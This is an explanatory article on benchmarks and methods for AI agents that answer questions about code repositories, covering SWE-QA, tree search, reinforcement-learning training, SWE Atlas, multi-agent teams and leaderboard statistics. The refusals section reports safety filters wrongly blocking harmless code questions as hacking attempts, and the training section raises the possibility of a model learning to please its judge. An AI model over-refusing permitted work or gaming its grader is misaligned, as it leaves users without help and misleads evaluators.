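An agent could answer the timeout question much as a developer would. It searches for `request_timeout`, opens `config.py` and sees the new name. It then searches for `config.timeout` and finds `app.py`, which mentions `Fetcher`, so it opens `fetcher.py` and finds the line. Each step gives the agent the name it needs for the next, and the agent doesn't need an index of the repository.

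The agent may also stop too soon. When asked where a setting takes effect, it may stop at `config.py`, which looks like a reasonable answer, and give a confident but wrong explanation. It can also use up its steps reading tests and manual pages. Each step adds text to the prompt, and the model usually receives all the earlier steps again, so long searches use many tokens.

SWE-QA compared two agents with the simpler methods, using six models from 2025. The agents could take at most ten steps per question. Scores are out of 100.

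| Model | Direct | RAG, functions | RAG, windows | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 50.80 | 63.40 | 64.86 | 57.44 | 65.88 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 54.61 | 62.96 | 65.39 | 64.00 | 68.57 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.47 | 60.08 | 62.44 | 67.72 | 66.18 |
| GLM-4.6 | 56.64 | 57.46 | 60.72 | 69.85 | 70.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.71 | 60.02 | 65.68 | 63.76 | 65.63 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.41 | 66.57 | 66.79 | 69.20 | 70.79 |

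Kimi K2 follows the usual order, scoring 51.47 with direct prompting, 62.44 with sliding windows and 67.72 with SWE-agent. Qwen3-Coder-30B is the clearest exception, scoring more than seven points lower with SWE-agent than with sliding windows. Peng and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble planning a search and using tools. But Qwen3-Coder-30B did slightly better with OpenHands than with RAG, so the harness matters too.

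Model size can't be the whole explanation, since the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B and Gemini 2.5 Pro also have lower totals with SWE-agent than with sliding windows. Their totals are lower because their SWE-agent answers lost points for clarity and relevance, even though those answers scored slightly higher on correctness and completeness combined. Only Qwen3-Coder-30B also did worse on correctness and completeness, scoring 17.8 out of 40 with SWE-agent and 20.2 with sliding windows.

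The agents used far more text than the other methods. The last column shows what the input for 1,000 questions would cost at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens.

| Method | Input tokens per question | Output tokens per question | Input cost, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 94 | 63 | $0.09 |
| RAG, functions | 3,042 | 130 | $3.04 |
| RAG, windows | 6,302 | 138 | $6.30 |
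| OpenHands | 87,045 | 1,930 | $87.05 |
| SWE-agent | 126,026 | 4,627 | $126.03 |

Peng and colleagues write that agents use about 100 times as many tokens as direct prompting, but in their figures the ratio is about 570 for OpenHands and 830 for SWE-agent.

The figure for sliding windows is probably too low. Ten windows in 6,302 tokens average about 630 tokens each, perhaps 60 lines of code, but the windows were supposed to have up to 500 lines. Either the windows were much shorter than described or the model received only part of each. RAG still uses fewer tokens than an agent, but the difference could be much smaller with full-length windows.

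Whether the agents' extra token use is worthwhile depends on the model. With GLM-4.6, OpenHands scored more than nine points above the better RAG method, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither agent had a higher total score than sliding windows.

### Files that agents never open

Qin and Xie also tested newer models on 287 of their cases. The Codex agent never came across any of the needed files in 27% of the cases with GPT-5.4 and 29% with GPT-5.5. A separate agent using the smaller GPT-5.4-mini missed them all in 35%. These tasks involve choosing files rather than answering questions, but an agent can't explain what happens in `fetcher.py` if it never opens that file.

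A plain search could have helped with some of these failures. In 17% of the cases, the search with Qwen3-Embedding-8B had a needed file in its top 20, while the agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, found none. The reverse happened in 10%.

Qin and Xie tested whether better starting files help by varying the files they gave Codex with GPT-5.5 at the start of 45 cases. Codex could then make up to 16 tool calls to search and read before choosing at most three files. In the table, F1 measures how well its final choice matched the needed files, from 0 to 1.

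| Files at the start | Cases where it saw a needed file | F1 of final choice | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 0.32 | 3.7 |
| Random files, none of them needed | 73% | 0.34 | 8.5 |
| Keyword search results | 80% | 0.40 | 6.2 |
| Combined embedding and RepoMap results | 80% | 0.40 | 5.4 |
| The needed files | 100% | 0.63 | 4.2 |

Starting with good search results helped the agent, but surprisingly, so did starting with useless files. The agent made more than twice as many tool calls after receiving the useless files, which suggests that it often stopped too early when it started with nothing. Even when it was given the needed files, its final choice was far from perfect. Each case ran only once per starting condition, so the small differences between the search methods are weak evidence that any one of them is better.

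### Exploring several paths

An ordinary agent follows one line of investigation, and a bad early choice can use up most of its steps. Peng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREPOQA*, from a group that overlaps with SWE-QA's, organised the search as a tree so that the agent could return to an earlier point and try something else. Each point in the tree, called a node, is one action and its result. A round works like this:

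1. The software picks a promising node that has fewer than three branches.
2. The model summarises what this path and its neighbouring branches have found, including what is still missing.
3. It chooses the next action: find a class, a function or a piece of code by name, search by meaning, view code, or finish.
4. The software carries out the action, and the model filters the result for useful evidence.
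5. The model scores how much the result helps with the question, and the software uses that score to update the averages of all the nodes leading to it.

The rule for picking a node comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. It chooses the branch with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *Q* is the branch's average score, *n* is how often the search has visited it, *N* is the number of visits to its parent, and *c* sets how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely tried. Suppose that, for the timeout question, reading about timeouts in the manual has an average score of 70 after eight visits, while following `config.timeout` has a score of 60 after one. With *c* = 20, the values are about 80.5 and 89.6, so the search goes back to `config.timeout` despite its lower average.

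Peng, Shi and colleagues tested this on SWE-QA's 720 questions, averaging the scores of three newer judges: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models that answered the questions were still from 2025. Both ordinary agents and the tree search had a limit of 15 steps.

| Model | Direct | Better RAG method | Better ordinary agent | DeepRepoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 51.65 | 56.90 | 65.02 | 65.90 |
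| Kimi K2 | 50.45 | 58.05 | 65.30 | 68.71 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 51.33 | 61.13 | 62.33 | 64.43 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.99 | 62.81 | 65.39 | 70.06 |

The tree search scored highest with every model, by 0.9 to 4.7 points. That is an improvement of 1% to 7%, a wider range than the "consistent 4-7%" in the paper's conclusion. One question was what scikit-learn's `StandardScaler` does to target variables, the values a model is supposed to predict. OpenHands found only code about the other inputs and wrongly assumed that the scaler treats targets the same way. The tree search found the documentation stating that the scaler ignores them.

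The new run also reversed one of SWE-QA's results. Splitting the code by function beat sliding windows for all four models, whereas windows had won for all six in the original run. The two runs used different judges and differed in some details of how they split the code, so they don't show which method is better. GPT-5.1's score with direct prompting was nine points lower in the new run, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

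Peng, Shi and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-Coder-480B, removing one part at a time. Removing the tree lowered the score by 2.3 points, to about the level of OpenHands, and removing the step that scores each result lowered it by 3.5. The paper attributes the improvement mainly to the tree search, but these figures suggest that judging whether a result is useful matters at least as much.

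The search also needs enough steps to score well. It scored 55.06 with at most five nodes, well below RAG, and 62.97 with ten. Twenty nodes gave 65.33, and thirty gave no further improvement. The searches that produced the best answers had usually reached the right file within two steps, while those that started in the wrong place and grew past 15 nodes almost never recovered.

The paper reports that the tree search uses fewer input tokens than ordinary agents, but its evidence for this is weak. The tree search used more input tokens than OpenHands for three of the four models, and about three times as many output tokens on average. The OpenHands token counts are also identical to those in the SWE-QA paper, where the limit was ten steps, so they probably don't come from the new runs, where the limit was 15.

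On another 30 questions about three Java projects, the methods ranked in a similar order. Direct prompting scored 37.52, OpenHands 59.51, the tree search 63.29 and Cursor 65.10.

### Training a small model to search

All of these systems use a model without further training. Lyu and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a single GPU, to explore repositories. Their agent has no index and can only search for keywords, view files and folders, and run a few read-only commands.

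The training had two stages and used 1,464 generated questions, separate from the 260 in the SWE-QA-Pro benchmark. In the first stage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 1,000 of the questions with the same tools, and Qwen3-8B was trained to imitate the complete record of each search. This teaches Qwen3-8B to call the tools and search sensibly. For the timeout question, the record would include Claude reading `config.py` and then searching for the new name.

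The second stage used reinforcement learning on the other 464 questions. The model attempted each question several times, and a judge model compared every answer with a reference answer from Claude Code. Training then made the model more likely to repeat the attempts that scored above the average for that question. With scores from 1 to 10 for each quality, the reward was

(0.3 × correctness + 0.2 × completeness + 0.2 × relevance + 0.1 × clarity + 0.2 × reasoning) / 10.

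The weights are meant to stop the model from earning a high reward just by writing well. A fluent but wrong answer scoring 3, 3, 9, 9 and 4 gets a reward of 0.50, while a correct but clumsy one scoring 9, 7, 9, 5 and 8 gets 0.80.

The table shows scores on SWE-QA-Pro, out of 50.

| Model | Direct prompting | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 26.61 | 30.03 |
| After imitation | 24.42 | 34.34 |
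| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 24.34 | 35.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.91 | 32.08 |
| GPT-4o | 26.58 | 33.08 |
| Devstral Small 2 (24B) | 25.44 | 37.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.69 | 40.67 |

The trained model overtook GPT-4o, which was old by then, and a version of Qwen3 four times its size. Imitation contributed 4.31 of the 5.36 points gained, and reinforcement learning contributed the other 1.05. Lyu and colleagues also tried imitation on all 1,464 questions, but it helped less than using the last 464 for reinforcement learning.

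The benchmark's judge scores the same five qualities as the reward, so the model could have partly learned to write answers that judges score highly. Lyu and colleagues used different judge models for training and testing and saw no obvious signs of this in the answers they read. The correctness score rose from 5.66 to 5.96 out of 10 in the second stage, so the improvement wasn't only in style.

After training, the model's scores with direct prompting fell by about two points, so it had become better at finding the answers in the files without learning more facts about the projects.

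## Questions that require running the program

A model that has read `config.py`, `app.py` and `fetcher.py can explain where the 30-second timeout takes effect. A developer may also want to know how long a user waits before seeing an error when the weather server is down. If the library behind `download` makes three attempts and pauses five seconds between them, the answer is 3 × 30 + 2 × 5 = 100 seconds. If an earlier report is still in a cache, the user may get old weather immediately. The answer depends on the installed version of the library, its settings and what the program did earlier. A patient reader might work this out, but it is easier to start the program, block the server and see what happens.

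*Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models predict a program's behaviour from reading alone. It uses 480 questions about test runs in 12 Python repositories, such as which lines a function executes or what value a variable holds at a certain point. The correct answers came from recordings of the runs. The models could search and read the files but couldn't run them.

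The best model, GPT-5.4, got 37.7% of the questions right. It got 81% right on properties that hold in every run, but only 7% on questions that required tracing values through a single run. For one SymPy function, it listed 260 links between a line that sets a variable and a line that uses it, when only 44 occurred. The marking program accepted only exact answers, so one error in a long list made the whole answer wrong. However, Taherkhani and colleagues read all 299 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers and judged only 7% to be formatting mistakes or near misses. Few people would want to answer these questions by reading the code either, since the median question involved 603 function calls.

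Running the program shows only how it behaves on the chosen inputs, so the agent still has to pick inputs that trigger the behaviour in question and then interpret the result.

### The codebase questions in SWE Atlas

The 124 codebase questions in SWE Atlas are for agents that can build and run the software. Professional engineers wrote them after getting to know 11 public repositories, including a mail server, a storage system and a tool for testing websites under heavy load. Raghavendra and colleagues count 38 questions about projects in Go, 31 in JavaScript or TypeScript, 29 in Python and 26 in C. All 26 C questions are about kitty, a terminal program, so one project accounts for about a fifth of the questions. The language labels are rough. Scale AI labels SimpleLogin as TypeScript, although its server is written in Python.

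The questions fall into five categories. The examples here are shortened.

| Category | Questions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and system design | 44 | 35% | What connection attempts does the mail server maddy make when the receiving server never responds? |
| Root-cause analysis | 37 | 30% | Why does Scapy, a tool for building network packets, match one gateway's replies to another's probes? |
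| Code onboarding | 28 | 23% | What layers make up the object that Scapy creates for a simple ping? |
| Security | 11 | 9% | What limits exist if someone points TruffleHog, a scanner for leaked passwords, at an internal address? |
| API and library integration | 4 | 3% | After a change to one byte of a packet, does Scapy compute new checksums or return cached bytes? |

The engineers deliberately left the questions underspecified, writing them as a developer might write to a coding assistant, usually without naming the files to open or the commands to run. Some questions contain a wrong guess. In one, a developer using the load-testing tool k6 suspects a measurement bug because the connection time is exactly zero for every request after the first. The time is zero because k6 reuses the open connection. The same message describes several other odd readings, each with its own explanation.

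Each repository is fixed at one commit and comes in a container, an isolated environment with the software's dependencies installed. The agent can start servers, send requests and write temporary scripts, but if it leaves any change in the project's code, its answer automatically fails. In one run, GPT-5.4 stayed within this rule by using a Go option that runs a test as if an extra file were in the repository.

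Most criteria are claims that an answer must contain, but Scale AI also allows negative criteria, which are claims that it must not contain. Raghavendra and colleagues' leaderboard page lists an average of 12.3 criteria per question, compared with 10.5 in their paper and the released dataset. The higher figure probably predates the final expert review, which would mean the review removed about one criterion in seven. Gaps in the dataset's numbering are consistent with this. For example, the criteria for one kitty question skip from 1.1 to 1.5.

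All the projects have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Raghavendra and colleagues think these licences make AI companies less likely to train on the projects. The researchers found no clear evidence of memorisation in the benchmark's test-writing and refactoring tasks, but they did not check the codebase questions.

### A reply that reaches the wrong person

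An agent may need to run the program to answer some questions, such as the one about SimpleLogin, the email forwarding service that sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. SimpleLogin keeps a table of contacts, each with a reply address, and looks up that address to decide where to send a reply.

Suppose the table contains these two rows:

| Contact | User | Reply address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | r7@example.com |
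| 2 | Ben | r7@example.com |

The database lets two contacts share a reply address, and the lookup function, `Contact.get_by`, returns whichever matching row comes first. A reply to this address might therefore go through Ana's account. If someone then deletes contact 1, the next reply goes through Ben's. If someone deletes both contacts, no contact matches, and SimpleLogin treats the message as undeliverable.

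The reference answer requires evidence for all of this. An agent can find the missing rule by reading the code, but the rest depends on what the table contains when a message arrives, so the agent has to set up the data itself.

GPT-5.4 started a database, connected it to SimpleLogin's code and created two contacts with the same reply address. It sent four test replies and recorded the contact, user and mailbox that each one reached. After it deleted one contact, a reply went to a different user, which reproduced the fault. But its answer failed because it never sent a reply that matched no contact.

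The answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed. Claude found the cause in the code but sent only one reply, and a single reply can't show the same address leading to two people. Gemini read the code but never reproduced the duplicate contacts.

### What goes with a high score

Raghavendra and colleagues compared seven models in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. The better models generally ran code more often and wrote longer answers. In *SWE Atlas is Complete*, Scale AI's post about the finished benchmark, Siegel (2026) writes that investigation "correlates directly with success". But a correlation across seven models is weak evidence that more investigation would help any one of them, because a more capable model may do more of everything.

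In a counterexample from the early results, GPT-5.2 made more than twice as many searches, file reads and code runs as Claude Opus 4.6, but both resolved 29.03% of the questions.

Answer length is even harder to interpret, because a longer answer has more room to satisfy ten or so criteria, and the grading itself could therefore produce the correlation. Scale AI's figures are also hard to reconcile. On their March 2026 leaderboard page, Raghavendra and colleagues described the experts' answers as shorter than every model's average. Their May paper gives the experts' average as 1,524 words, while the current leaderboard page lists the top models' answers at over 1,200 words.

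Some harnesses let an agent start sub-agents that each handle part of the work. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 started at least one in 96.5% of its runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 98.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro could also start them but did so in only 1.1% of its runs, and its scores were much lower. But sub-agents can't be essential to a high score, because the paper's highest-scoring system on these questions, GPT-5.4 in Codex, had no such tool at the time.

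Removing models' ability to run commands gives better evidence. In Raghavendra and colleagues' March results, models did much worse when they could only search and view files. Opus 4.6 fell from 29.03% to 16.1%, or from 36 questions to 20. The page also reports a drop from 29.03% to 17.7% for GPT-5.2 Codex, but the ranking on the same page lists that model at 21.77% and plain GPT-5.2 at 29.03%. One of the labels is probably wrong, so the size of the second drop is uncertain.

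In the same experiment, Opus 4.6 fully resolved 20 of these questions without running anything, so reading the code is sometimes enough. Some criteria clearly don't require running the program. *Can Coding Agents Become Engineers?* (Siegel, 2026) includes an example question about how the command `kitten @ ls` gets from one terminal to a running copy of kitty. One criterion for a question about this command only requires naming the two channels that kitty uses for such commands.

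### Several agents on one question

In *AgentRadio*, Ren, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of four agents would do better, using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on all 124 questions. In the simplest version, one agent divided the question and all four worked separately on their parts. In the version with negotiation, the agents explored first, agreed on how to divide the work and reviewed one another's findings. In the last version, they could also receive messages while they worked.

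| Set-up | Questions resolved | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 32.3% | $2.96 |
| One agent, best of six runs | 37.9% | $17.76 |
| Four agents, divided work | 39.5% | $5.38 |
| With negotiation | 51.6% | $15.59 |
| With live messages | 62.1% | $19.45 |

The single agent met 84.2% of the criteria, so most of its failed answers were probably partly right.

A question about MinIO, the storage system, shows how live messages can help. Five of the question's 16 criteria required records of individual requests, which MinIO doesn't print by default. In the team without live messages, one agent tried the wrong setting and gave up. Another found the right setting but didn't mention it, and the team agreed that no such records existed. In the team with live messages, an agent turned on the records for the shared server and told the others. The score rose from 11 criteria to all 16.

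Ren and colleagues argue that the improvement comes from how the agents work together and not just from spending more. The evidence for live messages is good, since adding them to the negotiating team gained 15 correct answers and lost two. The comparison with six single runs is less convincing. Ren and colleagues used the score of the best complete run, so a question that only one of the other five got right doesn't count. Picking the best of six answers to each question would give a higher score, though a real user would need a way to recognise the best answer.

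Dividing the work can also hurt performance. On architecture questions, which often involve many parts of a program, the four agents working separately resolved 13, while a single agent resolved 15.

### Missing parts and missing evidence

Raghavendra and colleagues used Opus 4.6 to sort top models' failed criteria into four groups. The GPT models mostly ran experiments but left out part of what the criteria required, as GPT-5.4 did with SimpleLogin. For the Claude models, the largest group was missing runtime evidence, at 46% of their failed criteria. These models often explained the code when the question had explicitly called for observations from a running program.

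These are shares of each family's failures, so they don't show which family fails more often. A model can fail in either way without writing anything false. For example, one criterion for a question about kitty requires proof that kitty was running, such as a process number or a log, so a correct explanation without that proof fails. This is reasonable when the developer asked for proof, since an explanation based only on reading may contain errors that neither the developer nor the model can detect.

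Running the software doesn't guarantee the right conclusion either. One of Ren and colleagues' examples is about Grafana, a program for monitoring other systems. Four of the nine criteria concern things that don't happen, such as Grafana selecting a data source automatically. Two teams of agents ran the relevant tests, and every agent concluded that these things do happen.

The March runs also had practical problems. Agents sometimes downloaded and compiled a programming language or started a database, and the command line became unstable in some sessions of more than 180 steps. Raghavendra and colleagues blame the harness for the instability. For most models, fewer than 15% of runs ended without an answer.

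### Details that the question doesn't mention

Raghavendra and colleagues print another Grafana question in full, with its 11 criteria. In it, a developer asks how alerts behave when many changes to the alert rules arrive while Grafana is already behind and a data source begins to time out. The developer wants to know what Grafana works on next, what happens to cancelled checks, whether results stay in order and how a normal run differs. Ten of the criteria correspond to parts of this request. The eleventh requires the answer to report how Grafana retries a failed check, which the developer didn't ask about, so an agent could answer the whole question and still fail.

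An engineer watching the same run might reasonably think that something other than the retry stood out more. The criterion could still be defended, because the developer describes a timeout and asks about any messages or timing patterns that stand out, and a retry after a timeout could well be one of them. The SimpleLogin case is similar, since the question is why replies reach the wrong user, and a message that matches no contact doesn't reach any user.

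*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists requiring something the prompt didn't request as a flaw in grading criteria. In its extreme example, a haiku about winter loses points for having no academic citations. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in grading code changes, where a criterion can demand a detail that the task left open. Among changes that solved the task, those that resembled the reference solution got higher scores.

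Raghavendra and colleagues respond that developers really do write vague requests, and that three experts audited the criteria and removed those that were too prescriptive. If the experts did remove one in seven, the audit was a real check. But a reviewer who has seen the reference answer may think a detail is obvious when someone reading only the question would not think to include it.

Other benchmarks have had this problem too. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, even though the prompts had been written from scratch and carefully reviewed. The audit counted a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt didn't state it and it was skipped by most of the models that had passed the task at least once. The rate in SWE Atlas may differ.

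When a question doesn't say which files to read or what to run, the agent has to work that out, which is a skill worth testing. But the agent partly has to guess what the question's author found interesting if the question doesn't say which facts the answer must report. If an answer left out retries, a developer who wanted to know about them could ask a follow-up question, but SWE Atlas allows only one message.

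Researchers could measure how many of the models' failures came from details that the questions didn't ask for. They would ask engineers who haven't seen the grading criteria to list what a complete answer to each question needs to cover, then regrade the models without the criteria that few engineers listed.

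## Comparing systems fairly

Of the benchmarks described so far, SWE Atlas has the most current results. These were the top five systems on Raghavendra and colleagues' leaderboard for the 124 codebase questions on 22 October 2026:

| System | Questions resolved | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 63.17% | ±5.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 59.95% | ±4.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 59.14% | ±4.88 |
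| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 57.26% | ±4.93 |
| GLM 5.2 in mini-SWE-agent | 48.12% | ±5.07 |

Scores have risen quickly. When Raghavendra and colleagues published their first table on 4 March, the best system was Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, with 31.5%. GPT-5.4 in Codex then reached 40.8%, and by the end of May GPT-5.5 led the table with 45.43%.

The text on the leaderboard page is older than its table. One passage gives the top models' score as 30%, while another gives it as 35% and lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 as the leaders. Quoting the text therefore understates the current best score by nearly half.

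### Newer models under different grading

Artificial Analysis has tested several models that are missing from that table. It uses the same 124 questions but a different judge and some reworded criteria, so its scores belong in a separate table. Most of the scores come from its *Claude Code vs. Codex* as of 24 November 2026, and the GLM-5.3 result comes from its *Codex vs. OpenCode* as of 22 November. The word in brackets is the effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before it answers.

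| Model | Harness | Questions resolved | Cost per task, whole index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Claude Code | 66% | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Claude Code | 66% | $11.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (medium) | Claude Code | 64% | $2.89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Claude Code | 60% | $44.22 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | Codex | 60% | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | Codex | 59% | $7.63 |
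| GLM-5.3 (max) | OpenCode | 59% | $5.41 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | Codex | 55% | $5.12 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | Codex | 46% | $1.22 |

Newer models don't always do better here. GPT-6.2 Astra scored four points lower than GPT-6 Astra, although it did better on the index's test of command-line work (64% against 58%). GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol. The four-point gap could easily be chance, but the 14-point gap is probably too large for that.

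### How much of a lead is luck

A score on Raghavendra and colleagues' leaderboard normally comes from three runs on each question, or 372 runs in all. Opus 5's 63.17% corresponds to 235 successful runs, compared with 223 for Fable 5.1 and 220 for GPT-6 Astra.

The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* of *n* independent runs is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.63 and *n* = 372, this gives 4.9 points, close to the ±5.01 in the table. Raghavendra and colleagues confirm that they calculate the margin from individual runs. But three runs on one question provide less information than single runs on three different questions. If the runs on a question always agreed, the second and third would add nothing, the effective *n* would be 124, and the margin would be 8.5 points.

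The truth lies somewhere in between. If *r* is the correlation between two runs on the same question, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for always the same, the margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + 2*r*)/372).

The paper's consistency figures, which cover all 284 tasks in SWE Atlas, including test writing and refactoring, give a rough idea of *r*. GPT-5.4 in Codex passed 43.5% of runs and passed 29.2% of tasks all three times. If every task were equally hard and every run independent, it would have passed only 0.435³, or about 8%, of tasks all three times. Its successes are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and about two-thirds of its successful runs were on tasks it passed every time.

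These two figures imply that *r* is between about 0.4 and 0.7, depending on how many of the other tasks GPT-5.4 passed twice and how many once. If Opus 5 is similarly consistent on the codebase questions, its margin is about seven points.

This margin allows for the possibility that another 124 questions would have been easier or harder. All the systems answered the same questions, though, so a reader who only wants to know which is best on these needs to allow only for random variation between runs. The margin on the difference between two systems is then roughly four to five points. Opus 5 leads Fable 5.1 by 3.2 points and GPT-6 Astra by 4.0, so there isn't good evidence for any particular order among the top three. All three are clearly ahead of GPT-5.5, the leader at the end of May, because the smallest gap is nearly 14 points and even the most cautious margin on a difference is about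 12.

To handle ties, the leaderboard sets a system's rank to one plus the number of systems whose lower limit is above that system's upper limit. By this rule, the first four systems in October tie for first, although the table's rows are numbered 1 to 24. In March, when the margins were over eight points (about what one run per question would give), nine systems tied for first.

Small subsets are even less reliable. Siegel reports that successive Claude Opus models roughly tripled their score on codebase questions in eight months, from about 17% to 49%, but that comparison used only 30 of the 124 questions. On the full set, Opus 4.7, the last model in the series, scored 40.3%. The models did improve, but the subset overstated the latest model's score by about nine points.

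### Average and reliable performance

Two systems with similar averages can differ a good deal in consistency. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 passed 34.9% of single runs across the suite and Sonnet 4.6 passed 31.6%, but Opus passed 22.9% of the tasks in all three runs and Sonnet passed 14.4%. Sonnet's successes were spread over more tasks, so one success from Sonnet is weaker evidence that it would pass the same task again.

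Another, more generous measure is the share of tasks that a system passes at least once in three tries. Raghavendra and colleagues found that this is typically two to three times the share passed every time. It shows what a system can sometimes do, but a developer who asks a question once should expect the single-run average, and usually can't tell whether the answer is a good one.

### One model, several scores

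The next table collects published scores for four models on the same 124 questions.

| Publisher | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues, October | 63.2 | 60.0 | 46.0 | 59.1 |
| Artificial Analysis, version 1.4 | 55 | 56 | 43 | – |
| Artificial Analysis, version 1.5 | – | – | 54 | 62 |
| Artificial Analysis, version 2.1 | – | 66 | – | 59 |
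| Meta | 52.7 | – | 53.5 | – |

Fable 5.1's scores in this table range from 56% to 66%, a wider spread than chance is likely to explain. The version 1.4 figures are from the summer editions of Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex* and *Antigravity SDK vs. Claude Code*. After the September change in grading, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 points more than before at the same effort setting. The new grading may not account for the whole increase, because the company may also have rerun the model.

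Even the ranking of two systems can change between sources. Opus 5 is 17 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on Raghavendra and colleagues' leaderboard but slightly behind it in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*. Meta's page is for one of its own models, which it lists ahead of both at 59.4%. The page doesn't give the harness, the judge or the number of runs. The effort settings also differed, with Meta reporting scores at "max" and the leaderboard at "xHigh", one level lower.

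### Harnesses and step limits

Raghavendra and colleagues ran four models both in the harness from each model's own company and in mini-SWE-agent, which only lets a model run commands. All four did better on the codebase questions in their own company's harness.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Company's own harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 40.8% | 4.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36.0% | 40.3% | 4.3 |
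| Opus 4.6 | 30.0% | 33.3% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.5% | 16.0% | 2.5 |

Any one of these differences could be luck, but all four going the same way would be a mild coincidence. Models also make more tool calls in these harnesses. Across the whole suite, Opus 4.6 averaged 100 per run in Claude Code and 56 in mini-SWE-agent.

For GPT-5.4, the extra work helped mostly on tasks it could already do some of the time. Codex raised the model's single-run average for the suite from 38.0% to 43.5%, but the share of tasks it passed in all three runs rose only from 28.9% to 29.2%.

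No harness is best for every model. In Artificial Analysis' November results, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 56% in Claude Code and 47% in Codex, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 34% in Claude Code and 38% in Codex, which is also OpenAI's. A ranking of models in a single harness therefore partly measures how well each model suits that harness. If each model runs in a different harness, the ranking compares whole products, which is what a buyer wants to know but is less informative about the models.

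Step limits can distort comparisons between older and newer models. On 28 July 2026, Raghavendra and colleagues announced that they had raised the limit in mini-SWE-agent from 250 steps to 500 for newer models such as GLM 5.2. GLM 5.2 scored 48.12%, while GLM 5 scored 20.5% before the change. The higher limit probably explains only a small part of that difference, because most models rarely failed to give an answer in the March runs, which used a different harness with a 250-step limit. But it could change the ranking of two models whose scores are a few points apart.

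### Refusals

Some models' safety filters wrongly flag harmless questions as hacking attempts. Raghavendra and colleagues saw this unusually often with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and scored the refusals as zero, because a real user would also have received no answer.

That is reasonable if the score is meant to describe the product, but it makes the score a poor measure of whether the model understands code. Fable 5 scored 39.0%, 21 points below Fable 5.1. Only 11 of the 124 questions are in the security category, so refusals there could account for at most nine of those points. But other questions about Scapy's network packets or TruffleHog's searches for passwords may also trigger the filters, and those two projects supply 22 of the questions. Without the number of refusals, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the filters and how much from a better model.

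If a provider's filter blocks a run, Artificial Analysis retries it up to ten times before scoring it zero. Some agents instead switch to another model, often a weaker one, and Artificial Analysis grades that model's answer. The Fable and Opus scores in its November table come from runs that allowed such switches, so they may include answers from another model.

A filter can lower a model's score even when blocked requests are sent to another model. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back*, Fable 5 scored about ten points lower on another coding benchmark after Anthropic added a filter that sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

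A fairer comparison of ability would leave out every question that any model refused and score all the models on the rest. Dropping only each model's own refusals would score the models on different sets of questions.

### What a higher score costs

In Artificial Analysis' results, higher effort settings often cost more without improving scores on codebase questions. Fable 5.2 scored between 60% and 64% at all five settings, from low to max, while its average cost per task rose from $2.49 to $44.22. GPT-6.2 Astra improved from 36% at low effort to 54% at medium, but scored only 54% or 55% at the three higher settings, while its cost rose from $1.20 at medium to $5.12 at the highest. These costs are averages over all three benchmarks in the index, so codebase questions alone may cost more or less. They are also based on per-token prices, but many developers have subscriptions instead.

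A higher effort setting did help Fable 5.2 change code. On the index's test of whether a project's maintainer would accept a change, it scored 31% at low effort and 49% at high. Someone who mostly wants explanations could therefore choose a lower effort setting than someone who wants finished code.

Raghavendra and colleagues give costs for the codebase and test-writing tasks together. Gemini 3 Flash cost about $0.35 per task and passed about 15%, while GPT-5.4 cost about $1.90 and passed about 40%. That is about $2.30 per success for Gemini and $4.75 for GPT-5.4. Gemini looks like the better deal only if we ignore wrong answers, and a developer would have to spot about six of them for every right one.

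### A checklist for reading a published score

1. **Date and version.** Check the date of the table itself, and compare scores only if the questions, criteria and judge are the same. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* includes a similar warning about comparing different versions of its index.

2. **Who ran the test.** If a company reports its own model's score, look for an independent one. Check whether it also ran its competitors' models, and with what settings.

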